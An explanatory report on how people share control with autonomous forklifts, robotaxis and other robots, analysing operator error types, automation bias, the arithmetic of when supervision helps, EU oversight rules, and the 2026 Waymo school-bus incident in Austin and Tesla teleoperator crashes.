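# Human error as a safety risk when people share control of autonomous robots

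## How people and robots share control, and how the person can be wrong

Many machines that can drive, fly or lift loads on their own still have a person in charge. That person may ride on the machine, stand near it or watch it on a screen in another city. Some steer, some respond to prompts from the machine, and some wait for hours in case something goes wrong. Engineers call an arrangement shared control when a person and an automated system both influence what one machine does. The operator is the person, whether supervising, advising or steering. Authority is the power to decide what the machine does when the operator and the automated system conflict.

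Companies and regulators usually include a human operator for safety, but a mistaken operator with authority over the machine can change its action from the right one to the wrong one. Removing that authority also carries risk, because machines make mistakes too, sometimes ones that any bystander would notice.

### The ordinary view, and the law

Most people would say, with good reason, that a robot is safer if someone can stop or redirect it. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) recalled a 2012 talk in which Sebastian Thrun, who led the early work on Google's self-driving car, conceded that the car's sensing could not yet deal reliably with a plastic bag blowing across the road or a police officer signalling traffic to stop. People can tell at a glance that they may ignore the bag but must obey the officer. Zilberstein put this ability to observe or infer what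 is going on first among the reasons for keeping a person involved. In this view, the operator only makes the robot safer, because they leave it alone when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that software can decide routine matters by itself, but that in high-risk uses such as surgical robots it should serve only as a support tool, with a person making the final decision. They think a design that lets algorithms overrule human adjustments undermines the core of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 in the debate over autonomous weapons. Their condition is that the person understands the system and has enough time to make an informed choice. Much of the trouble with shared control starts when that condition isn't met but the person still makes the final decision.

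The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act writes into law the common view that human oversight reduces risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output "in any particular situation", and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

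Article 14 names one human weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Overseers must be in a position to "remain aware" of this bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the provider's duty as one of enabling awareness. This is a modest duty, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. The article's list of what overseers must be able to do also omits the opposite mistake, the false override, in which a person replaces the machine's right action with a wrong one, so an operator can satisfy every item on the list and still make this mistake repeatedly.

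None of this is legally binding yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were late, and an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates. The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly. Motor vehicles and drones were already in that group, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows, so Article 14 will apply only indirectly to most of the robots that people worry about. For machinery, the European Commission has to write matching requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

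The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for remote supervisors, and they allow the person much less than Article 14, which gives a general power to override. The testing company Intertek stressed in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), the remote supervisor of a self-driving machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. These actions must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must keep performing its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

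### Ways to divide authority

Suppose an operator upstairs in a warehouse supervises several driverless forklifts through cameras. One forklift has stopped where two aisles cross because its laser scanner, mounted near the floor, has detected the legs of a worker crouching behind a stack of pallets. Its camera is high on the mast and shows the pallets but not the worker. The forklift's plan is to wait, but the operator sees an empty aisle and wants it to go. What the forklift does depends on the arbitration, which is the rule that turns the person's input and the machine's own plan into one action.

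In the lightest arrangement, the person only gives advice. The forklift sends the operator a picture and a question, such as whether the way is clear, and continues to choose its own path and speed after the operator answers. Whether a wrong "yes" does harm depends on how the software uses it. If it cancels the scanner's detection, the forklift drives at the worker, but if the software weighs it alongside the scanner's evidence, the forklift may stay where it is. On public roads, this arrangement is called remote assistance. In Austin in January 2026, a remote assistant gave a robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus.

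The operator can also take over, so that person and machine alternate in full control. Researchers call this traded control. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. When the warehouse operator picks up the joystick, the forklift stops following its own plan to wait and moves as directed by the operator, who believes the aisle is empty.

Blending keeps both parties in play at every moment. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, whose survey *Shared Control/Autonomy* covers 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, found input blending in 32 of them, often as a weighted combination of the two commands:

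action = *w* × operator's command + (1 − *w*) × machine's command

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the operator's share. Suppose the operator asks for 1 metre per second, the planning software's command is 0, and *w* is one half. The forklift then rolls towards the worker at half a metre per second, a speed neither the operator nor the software chose. Averaging works well when the two commands differ a little, but when one party is right and the other is badly wrong, the average can be a milder version of the wrong action.

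A veto is narrower than any of these because it lets the operator block an action but not choose another. An operator with only a veto can stop the forklift but cannot send it down the aisle, so the mistake about the empty aisle has no effect. The remaining possible mistake is to stop a forklift that was moving properly. This usually causes a delay of a few minutes, but a forklift that halts with its load across a fire door is a hazard.

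The machine can also hold the veto. The operator drives, and software called a safety filter blocks any command that it predicts would lead to an unsafe state. Here it would keep the forklift out of the aisle and protect the worker. Zilberstein argued more generally for a similar approach. He called a system "strong" if it always stays in a safe state even when its operators respond late and make errors. One way he proposed to achieve this was to have the machine override human actions that lead to dead ends, which are situations from which it can no longer reach its goal even with help. But the software can also be wrong. If the scanner mistakes a hanging strip of plastic film for a pair of legs, the forklift will not move even though the operator is right that the aisle is empty.

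Real machines mix these arrangements. One vehicle may accept advice, allow a takeover and keep an automatic brake throughout. Authority can also shift as conditions change. Hagenow and colleagues describe one system that hands authority back to the operator as the robot's vision gets worse, and another that measures how attentive the operator is and allows closer passes to obstacles when attention is high. Attention is probably the more useful of the two signals for catching operator error, but it is incomplete, because an operator who is watching the screen closely can still miss a worker hidden behind pallets.

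### Four errors that can look the same

The operator and the forklift must each infer what is in the aisle. Each forms a state estimate, which is what a person or machine takes to be true of the situation now, such as where things are and what they are doing. The forklift computes its estimate from laser returns, while the operator relies on video, memory and expectation. In the warehouse, the two estimates differ only on whether anyone is behind the pallets, and the whole disagreement about going or waiting follows from that difference. The operator does not want to hurt anyone and would withdraw the order to go if the forklift's software could show the crouching worker on the operator's screen.

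An order reflects both what the operator wants to happen and what the operator believes about the situation, and a robot that simply obeys acts on both. Separating four kinds of operator error is useful because the same push on the joystick can come from more than one of them.

The simplest error is a slip of the hand. The operator knows the worker is there and means to reverse, but pushes the stick forward. The second is a wrong state estimate, as in the example so far, where the operator carries out the intended action, which would be sensible if the aisle were empty. An operator with a correct estimate may also make a bad choice, such as seeing the worker and driving on in the expectation that he will get out of the way. The last is failure to act, where the forklift is heading for something its scanner has missed and the operator could stop it but does not. Zilberstein had slips and failures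 to act in mind when he warned that operators may take an incorrect action unintentionally or fail to take over when asked. These categories overlap somewhat, because an operator who fails to act has often failed to notice the hazard, which is itself a wrong state estimate.

Each kind of error needs a different remedy. Software that smooths or corrects joystick input can deal with a slip, because it only has to infer what the operator meant. It helps much less when the operator moves the joystick as intended but is wrong about the aisle. That operator needs better information about the aisle, or a machine that limits its response to the command. Training, rules or a machine veto can address a bad choice made with full knowledge. Alarms, changes to workload, or a machine that can reach a safe state without help can address a failure to act.

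Research on shared control tends to focus on correcting the person's input. Hagenow and colleagues sorted 195 papers by the main benefit to the person and put 111 of them under improving the quality of human input, which they describe as often imperfect or coarse. One project in that group modelled novice remote drivers as experts whose commands contain added noise. This describes an unsteady hand reasonably well, but not a confident, well-executed order based on a false belief. The studies are also small: 41 of the papers had fewer than two participants, and among those with more than two the median was ten. Ten people in a laboratory session can show whether an interface is pleasant or quick to use, but they are too few to show whether a trained operator misreads a scene once in several thousand decisions, an error rate that matters a great deal.

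### Where wrong state estimates come from

A remote operator knows little beyond what the display shows. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, call the display a user's window to the world and ask designers to show every relationship the user needs to understand what is happening. A camera on a mast does not meet this standard when something important is low or off to one side, and the picture gives no sign of what it leaves out.

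Giving operators more data does not always prevent errors. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that signals can mask one another, and that operators may overlook or misunderstand a signal on the screen. For example, an operator supervising six forklifts, each with its own alerts, may miss the decisive information even when it is displayed. The researchers' advice is based on a review of 120 articles and comments from practitioners who tried it, so it describes what tends to go wrong but does not give error rates.

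Delay makes even a complete picture wrong. Suppose the forklift moves at 2 metres per second and the video arrives half a second late. The forklift is then a metre further on than the video shows. If the operator takes another second to react, it has moved three metres since the image was captured, not counting the time the command takes to reach it. Delay was one of the original reasons for sharing control. Hagenow and colleagues note that engineers developed many of the early methods for remote space operations, where time lag and poor perception ruled out more direct control from the ground.

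Long periods of monitoring also lead to human error, but more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge originally described this problem in her 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation degrade, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. A forklift operator who has watched ten thousand uneventful crossings has had no practice handling a difficult one and has little reason to watch the next one closely.

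Psychologists distinguish two habits that grow in these conditions. Automation bias is accepting the machine's output without checking it, as when the forklift's display marks the aisle as clear and the operator doesn't look. Complacency is checking a trusted machine less often than its reliability warrants. In a 2010 review that remains the standard account, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated the two as overlapping results of how people spread their attention. They reported both habits in experts and novices, and concluded that practice does not simply remove complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they were right, Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of the bias will not do much by itself.

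Newer evidence points the same way, although much of it comes from software rather than robots. Mitchell and colleagues collect reports of "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally ask for permission. These users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Theirs is a position paper, and approving a file edit is not the same as clearing a two-tonne vehicle to move, but an operator who answers "clear" for the two-hundredth time in a shift is doing a very similar job.

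Taking over after a period of inattention is dangerous for a related reason: the person has control before they understand the situation well enough to use it. Zilberstein cites driving research in which drivers who did not look across a curve some five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. If a car hands over control with less time than that, the driver may understand the road ahead too late. The same applies to a forklift operator who was paying attention to another machine when asked to take over.

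The last common cause is confusion about the machine's mode, when the operator judges the aisle correctly but is wrong about who or what is controlling the forklift. An operator who has forgotten switching to manual an hour ago may expect automatic braking that is no longer active. One who wrongly believes the forklift is under manual control may push the joystick harder when nothing happens, and the command may suddenly take effect when the mode changes. Some of the designs in the survey by Hagenow and colleagues address this directly, for instance with a controller that signals through touch how much autonomy the robot currently has. The machinery rules on EUR-Lex address a more basic confusion by requiring every remote-control unit to identify clearly which machine it controls.

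Complacency and automation bias mainly cause the operator to miss the machine's errors. A narrow view, a delayed picture or a mistake about which mode the machine is in can also cause the operator to interfere when the machine is right.

### The break-even sum

Whether supervision helps depends on how those two kinds of damage compare, and one can be much larger than the other. The figures below illustrate this but do not describe any particular robot.

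A supervisor can correct most of a robot's errors and still raise the overall error rate. Suppose an autonomous forklift makes one wrong decision in 1,000, and a supervisor who watches every decision corrects 90% of the wrong ones but wrongly overrides 1% of the right ones. Over 100,000 decisions, the forklift alone would make 100 errors. The supervisor would correct all but 10 of these but would also wrongly override 999 of the 99,900 right decisions. The total would be 1,009 errors, about ten times as many as without the supervisor.

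This is because right decisions are much more common than wrong ones. Of the 1,089 times this supervisor steps in, only 90 are justified, or about one in twelve.

In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and *f* the false-override rate, meaning the share of right decisions that the supervisor spoils. The error rate under supervision is

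*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the machine's errors that slip past, and the second counts the new ones. Supervision helps only if this sum is smaller than *e*, which rearranges to

*f* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.9, the limit on *f* is about 0.0009, or 0.09%, so the supervisor may spoil no more than about one right decision in 1,110. Better vigilance hardly changes this, since a supervisor who caught every error could still spoil only about 0.1% of right decisions. If the forklift were better and erred only once in 10,000 decisions, the limit would fall to about 0.009%, and if Bainbridge was right, its supervisor would also be less skilled and less alert.

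The result is very different if the forklift signals for help only when its confidence is low. Suppose on its own it would be wrong in 30% of these cases, and the supervisor is as good as before. The supervisor misses a tenth of the forklift's errors, which leaves 3%, and turns 1% of the 70% it would get right into errors, which adds 0.7%. The error rate in these cases falls from 30% to 3.7%.

| | Supervisor watches every decision | Supervisor sees only the unsure ones |
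|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the robot alone | 0.1% | 30% |
| Robot errors that slip past | 0.01% | 3% |
| New errors from false overrides | about 1% | 0.7% |
| Error rate with the supervisor | about 1.01% | 3.7% |
| False-override rate at which supervision stops helping | about 0.09% | about 39% |

A supervisor with the same habits is a hazard in the first column but a large benefit in the second, where they could wrongly override more than a third of the robot's correct decisions before doing net harm.

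This depends on the forklift registering uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. Hagenow and colleagues describe several triggers that researchers use for requesting help, such as drifting off the intended path, failing to find a good plan, or a low estimated chance of success. None of them catches an error that the machine makes with confidence. Say the forklift refers 200 of its 100,000 decisions to the supervisor, and those 200 include 60 of its 100 errors. With the supervisor's help, those 60 errors fall to about 7, while the other 40 remain. The total of about 47 is less than half of what the forklift makes alone and far below the 1,009 under constant supervision, but the supervisor never sees 40 of those errors.

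The calculations rest on assumptions that fail in real cases, such as that all errors do equal harm. If a false override does only a hundredth as much harm as a missed machine error, the limit on false overrides in the first column rises a hundredfold, from 0.09% to about 9%, which an ordinary careful person can meet. This is a good argument for giving a remote supervisor a stop button but not a joystick, roughly as the machinery rules do. The argument holds only where stopping does little harm. A forklift can usually wait in an aisle, but a car cannot safely stop on a railway crossing, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

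The sums also assume that the supervisor's errors are independent of the machine's, so that the 90% and the 1% stay the same however hard the scene is. That is doubtful in the difficult cases where it matters, because scenes that leave a machine unsure are often hard for people too. If the supervisor and the forklift look through the same dirty lens, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the supervisor in the second column catches only 60% of the forklift's errors in these cases and spoils 20% of its right decisions, the error rate falls only from 30% to 26%. With 50% and 25%, it rises to 32.5%, which is worse than letting the forklift decide alone.

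## Austin, January 2026: a remote helper gives a robotaxi a wrong answer

On 12 January 2026 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a question about the bus to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past while pupils were boarding. There was no crash. The car had used the arrangement that seems safest in theory, in which it acts alone when its confidence is high and refers uncertain cases to a person.

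### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the order of events. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. The street has two through-lanes each way, an eastbound left-turn lane and no central divider. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

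The empty Waymo car was heading east in the left through-lane, towards the bus, and was the first vehicle to stop. So far the software had acted correctly without human help, since assistants do not watch cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it, between the bus and the Waymo. Each may have briefly hidden part of the bus from the Waymo's cameras, but the NTSB does not say whether this affected the software.

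The Waymo asked the remote helper, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Its state estimate had been good enough to make it stop, but evidently left some uncertainty about whether it had to stay stopped. The degree of uncertainty is unknown, as is whether it concerned the bus, the lights or both.

The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, had no prior knowledge of the scene. While the Waymo waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's other side. The assistant then answered "No". The Waymo moved off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently driven by people.

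The largest gap in this account is what the assistant saw. The NTSB has not described the picture on the screen, how long the assistant studied it or how quickly the assistant answered. The error could have been a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, or a wrong state estimate. The question was confusing because it combined two facts but allowed only one answer. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The traffic may also have misled the assistant, because someone who sees car after car drive by could easily conclude that the bus is not loading. That is a guess, and the final report may rule it out.

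### How remote assistance works

Most public information about remote assistance comes from the companies that use it. In early 2026, seven of them answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, objected to Markey's comparison of remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. A Waymo assistant handles one request, usually in seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

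The car's software starts the exchange by sending a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that might close either of two lanes. McNamara wrote that it may do so even when it could confidently proceed. While it waits, the software keeps processing sensor data, and it resolves most questions before an answer arrives. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Assistants handle only the types of request for which they have passed a test.

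According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras, and can see a 3D drawing of what the software has detected around the car. If the software has failed to register a stop arm, the drawing will probably leave it out too. An assistant who relies on the drawing and barely checks the video will then confirm the software's mistake. This is a form of automation bias, though nobody has shown that it happened in Austin.

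An assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, but the formal decision rests with the software, which evaluates the input and can reject it. McNamara pointed to a video in which a car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. He wrote that Waymo designs the software to refuse unsafe paths and checks this with every new release.

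A suggested path is easier to check than an answer to a question of fact. If a remote assistant suggests a path, the car's sensors can still detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the question was about something the sensors had not settled, so the software had less to test the answer against. A collision check would not have helped much either, because the lane ahead was probably clear when the Waymo moved off. The law makes drivers wait because a child could step into that lane a second later. The assistant could not steer or brake, but the answer still had the effect of a false override.

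Assistants can also be useful in the way the companies describe. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later told the car to move to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. Telling a car to pull over after a crash requires much less interpretation than deciding whether a distant bus has its signals on.

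### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, and his office drew on their replies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*. *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argued that the Austin incident casts doubt on them.

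The assurances cover less than they seem to. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a robotaxi can only check guidance against its own estimate of reality. It can reject guidance that conflicts with a correct estimate, but if the estimate is wrong or undecided, bad guidance may be consistent with it. Waymo promised less, saying that its system "can" reject suggestions.

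None of the seven would disclose how often people intervene. McNamara called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging the software, partly because the software withdraws so many of them. Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but it did not give the total number.

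Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on how often assistants can help its cars. The company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and its cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If a typical request took 20 seconds, assistants could answer at most about five per ride, and the true number is surely lower because they also wait between requests and some handle crashes and towing. So the cars do most of their driving without advice, as Waymo says. But even one answer in every hundred rides would mean 4,000 a week, so a rare kind of human error could still recur.

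Markey's office put more weight on where the assistants work and how quickly data reaches them.

| Company | Where assistants work | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
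| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds within the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. No other company in the inquiry used staff abroad. The only other assistants without a US licence were a few at Motional who could not get one because of a disability. Markey's office argued that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US test and that distance adds delay and security risks. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a dangerous threshold for remote assistance. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

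McNamara replied that Waymo trains its overseas staff in local US road rules, tests their English and leaves the most complex emergencies to an entirely US-based team. All assistants need a clean five-year driving record, retrain every six months and lose their certification immediately after a mistake. In 2025 the testing firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's voluntary guidance. Waymo also measures each assistant's accuracy and speed but has not published the results. Outsiders would need the accuracy figures to work out whether asking a person makes the car safer.

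The Austin case fits Markey's general worry better than his specific ones. The assistant who gave the wrong answer worked in Michigan, where the usual delay is 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still. Unless the connection was exceptionally bad that morning, the delayed picture would still have shown a bus with its arms out. The office asked whether the assistant held a US licence, and someone working in Michigan probably did.

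### The part that software played

Human error explains only some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees recalls, had opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A news report prompted it, about a Waymo that came out of a side street and drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to pupils getting off.

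Waymo traced a group of such incidents to a software change, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and on 10 December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

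The recall report does not mention remote assistance. By Waymo's account, the machine made the mistakes in these incidents on its own, so taking people out of the system would not have helped. A person with a stop button might have prevented some of the incidents.

The fault does not explain every violation either. A school district spokesman told CBS News, in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, that Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin between the start of the school year and 1 December, so at least eight were outside the group that Waymo tied to the fault. By the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The car on East Oltorf Street should have been running the corrected software, and it stopped and waited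 for the assistant's answer. The fix may have worked that morning until the assistant's "No" overrode it.

Human drivers set a low standard for comparison. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 survey estimate of about 39.3 million illegal passings a year in the United States. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that the Austin events involved no collisions. He also said he was confident that Waymo's cars did better than people. He may be right, but checking would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars meet and how many they pass. NHTSA asked for both figures in December 2025.

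### The investigations and the rules

In that request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA also asked what part remote assistants play in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and demanded video of every incident involving them. Waymo says it logs every interaction, so the evidence should exist. No public count yet separates the cases where a car passed a bus after a person's answer from those that the software caused alone.

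More incidents followed. The NTSB is looking at one from 14 January, when a Waymo passed a bus on a route for pupils with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported another on 25 March. In November, the school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when pupils ride the buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

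On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, replacing the 2025 evaluation. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the regulator wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

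The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the Austin investigation as ongoing in June 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

No industry-wide federal standards govern remote assistance. California has training requirements, which Zoox cited in its letter to Markey, and Zoox also operates under a federal exemption with conditions on training and reporting. Markey's office has asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote staff and says he is working on legislation with "strict guardrails". If those rules cover only licences, location and delay, an assistant in Michigan with a good connection could comply with all of them and still give the same wrong answer as in Austin. Requiring companies to report how often assistants answer each type of question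 wrongly would address the problem more directly.

### Three ways to keep the car where it was

The car was already correctly stopped when it requested help, so a safer arbitration rule only had to make it harder for a single answer to make it move. To estimate roughly how much traffic this would block, suppose that a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, or ten a minute, and that Waymo's cars request help with 5,000 buses a week.

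Waymo could put the question to two assistants and let the car go only if both said "No". Both would be looking at the same video, so the same images could mislead them. If each wrongly says "No" to one loading bus in 100, and half of those errors come from images that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong about once in 200, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were unrelated. At 15 seconds an answer, the second check would add only about 21 hours a week to the 11,760 that Waymo's assistants already work. If the second answer comes ten seconds after the first, a car that didn't need to stop will hold up one or two more vehicles.

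The software could instead reject a "No" that contradicts its own evidence. Once it had detected a stop arm or flashing red lights, the car would stay stopped whatever the assistant answered. Formal models of obedience address how far an order should change a machine's beliefs, but a fixed rule doesn't need them. In Austin, the rule would have kept the car stopped if, when the software sent its question, it had detected the stop arms with fairly high confidence and only the lights were uncertain. The rule would not have helped if the software had detected little more than a large yellow vehicle, because the "No" would not have contradicted that evidence.

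This rule can hold up traffic when the software is wrong. For example, low sun glinting off the lamps of a bus parked for the day could make the software detect flashing lights. The assistant could see that the bus was empty but would be unable to get the car to move. On a street with one lane each way, a 20-minute stop would hold up as many as 200 vehicles, minus any that drove around the car. Waymo could let a second, more senior assistant release the car after a closer look, but this would bring back a smaller chance of the original mistake.

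A simpler rule is for the car to wait until the bus's arms fold and its lights go off, whatever anyone tells it. If the bus really is loading, other drivers wait no longer than the law already requires, and in Austin the rule would probably have held back the car behind the Waymo as well. The drawback is needless delay from false alarms. Suppose that one question in 50 concerns a bus that is not loading, and that the car waits two minutes before it lets an assistant release it. Across all of Waymo's cities, that makes 100 needless stops a week, each delaying up to 20 vehicles. For school buses this seems acceptable, and the rule would have worked on 12 January even if the assistant's picture was useless, provided the car could tell that the signals had not yet ended.

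It would be a poor rule for other kinds of doubt, because a broken traffic light can stay dark all evening, while a loading bus normally drives off after a short time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that from about 5 p.m. requests came in faster than assistants could handle them, and that some cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m.

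Between noon and 11 p.m. the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Ordinary traffic jams and other drivers caused some of these, so the total overstates the effect of waiting for an answer. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but staff had to retrieve others, and emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Requiring two assistants to agree on every dark signal would have made the queue longer. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests for help and a way to mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces how often they need help.

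## Tesla: crashes after a person took control from the software

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions while the car's software decides how to move, but Tesla's remote staff can steer, brake and accelerate a robotaxi that has got stuck. By the end of September 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote driver was at the controls. The driver of an ordinary Tesla can also override the driving software at once by pressing the accelerator. In June 2026, a driver in Katy, Texas, pressed the pedal all the way down while the software was engaged, and the car hit a house and killed a woman inside.

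### What the remote drivers hit

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla was for most of a year the only robotaxi operator to redact its account of every crash, saying that publication would harm it financially. It released the accounts in May 2026. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) identifies two crashes in Austin that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. A later batch of reports included a third such crash, in Houston.

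| | Austin, July 2025 | Austin, January 2026 | Houston, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software had done | Stopped at the right side of the street and not gone on | Driven along a street, then stopped | Stopped on a dead-end residential road |
| Who asked for help | Safety monitor in the car | Safety monitor in the car | Not stated |
| What the remote driver hit | Metal fence | Construction barricade | Tree stump |
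| Speed | 8 mph | 9 mph | 2 mph |
| Injury reported | One, minor, no hospital stay | None | None |

In July the remote driver turned left towards the far side of the street, mounted the kerb and hit the fence. Tesla's filing records a minor injury without hospitalisation, and WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* identifies the injured person as the safety monitor, an employee who rides along to watch the car. The list of crashes compiled by Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, omits the injury. Tesla also reported a hospitalisation that month from a different crash, in which an SUV ran into the back of a robotaxi that was giving way to traffic.

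The January crash scraped the left front wing and tyre. It happened at 03:44, when it was probably dark, according to a copy of the filing on a robotaxi-tracking site, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The Houston crash happened on a clear afternoon. In the filing for the Houston crash, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, Tesla wrote that the car went onto a grassy slope during the rescue and then struck a "hidden" stump.

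An analyst's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), found two more crashes in later reports. In four of the five cases, according to the newsletter, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover.

In each case the software had stopped making progress before the remote driver took over, and in Austin an employee on the spot had asked for help. These crashes therefore differ from the clearest false overrides, in which a person interrupts a machine that is doing well. Moving the car was probably the right decision each time, and the mistake was where the remote driver steered it. Still, each of the three cars in the table was stationary and doing no damage until a person drove it.

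### Steering by video

A driver steers by turning the wheel, seeing what the car does and adjusting. Remote driving adds two delays to this loop, one while the picture travels to the operator and one while the command travels back. Tesla gave Senator Markey's office no figure for either delay, so this example assumes they total half a second. Like the forklift, the car keeps moving during the delay. At 9 mph it travels about 2 metres, or about 6 if the operator also takes a second to think.

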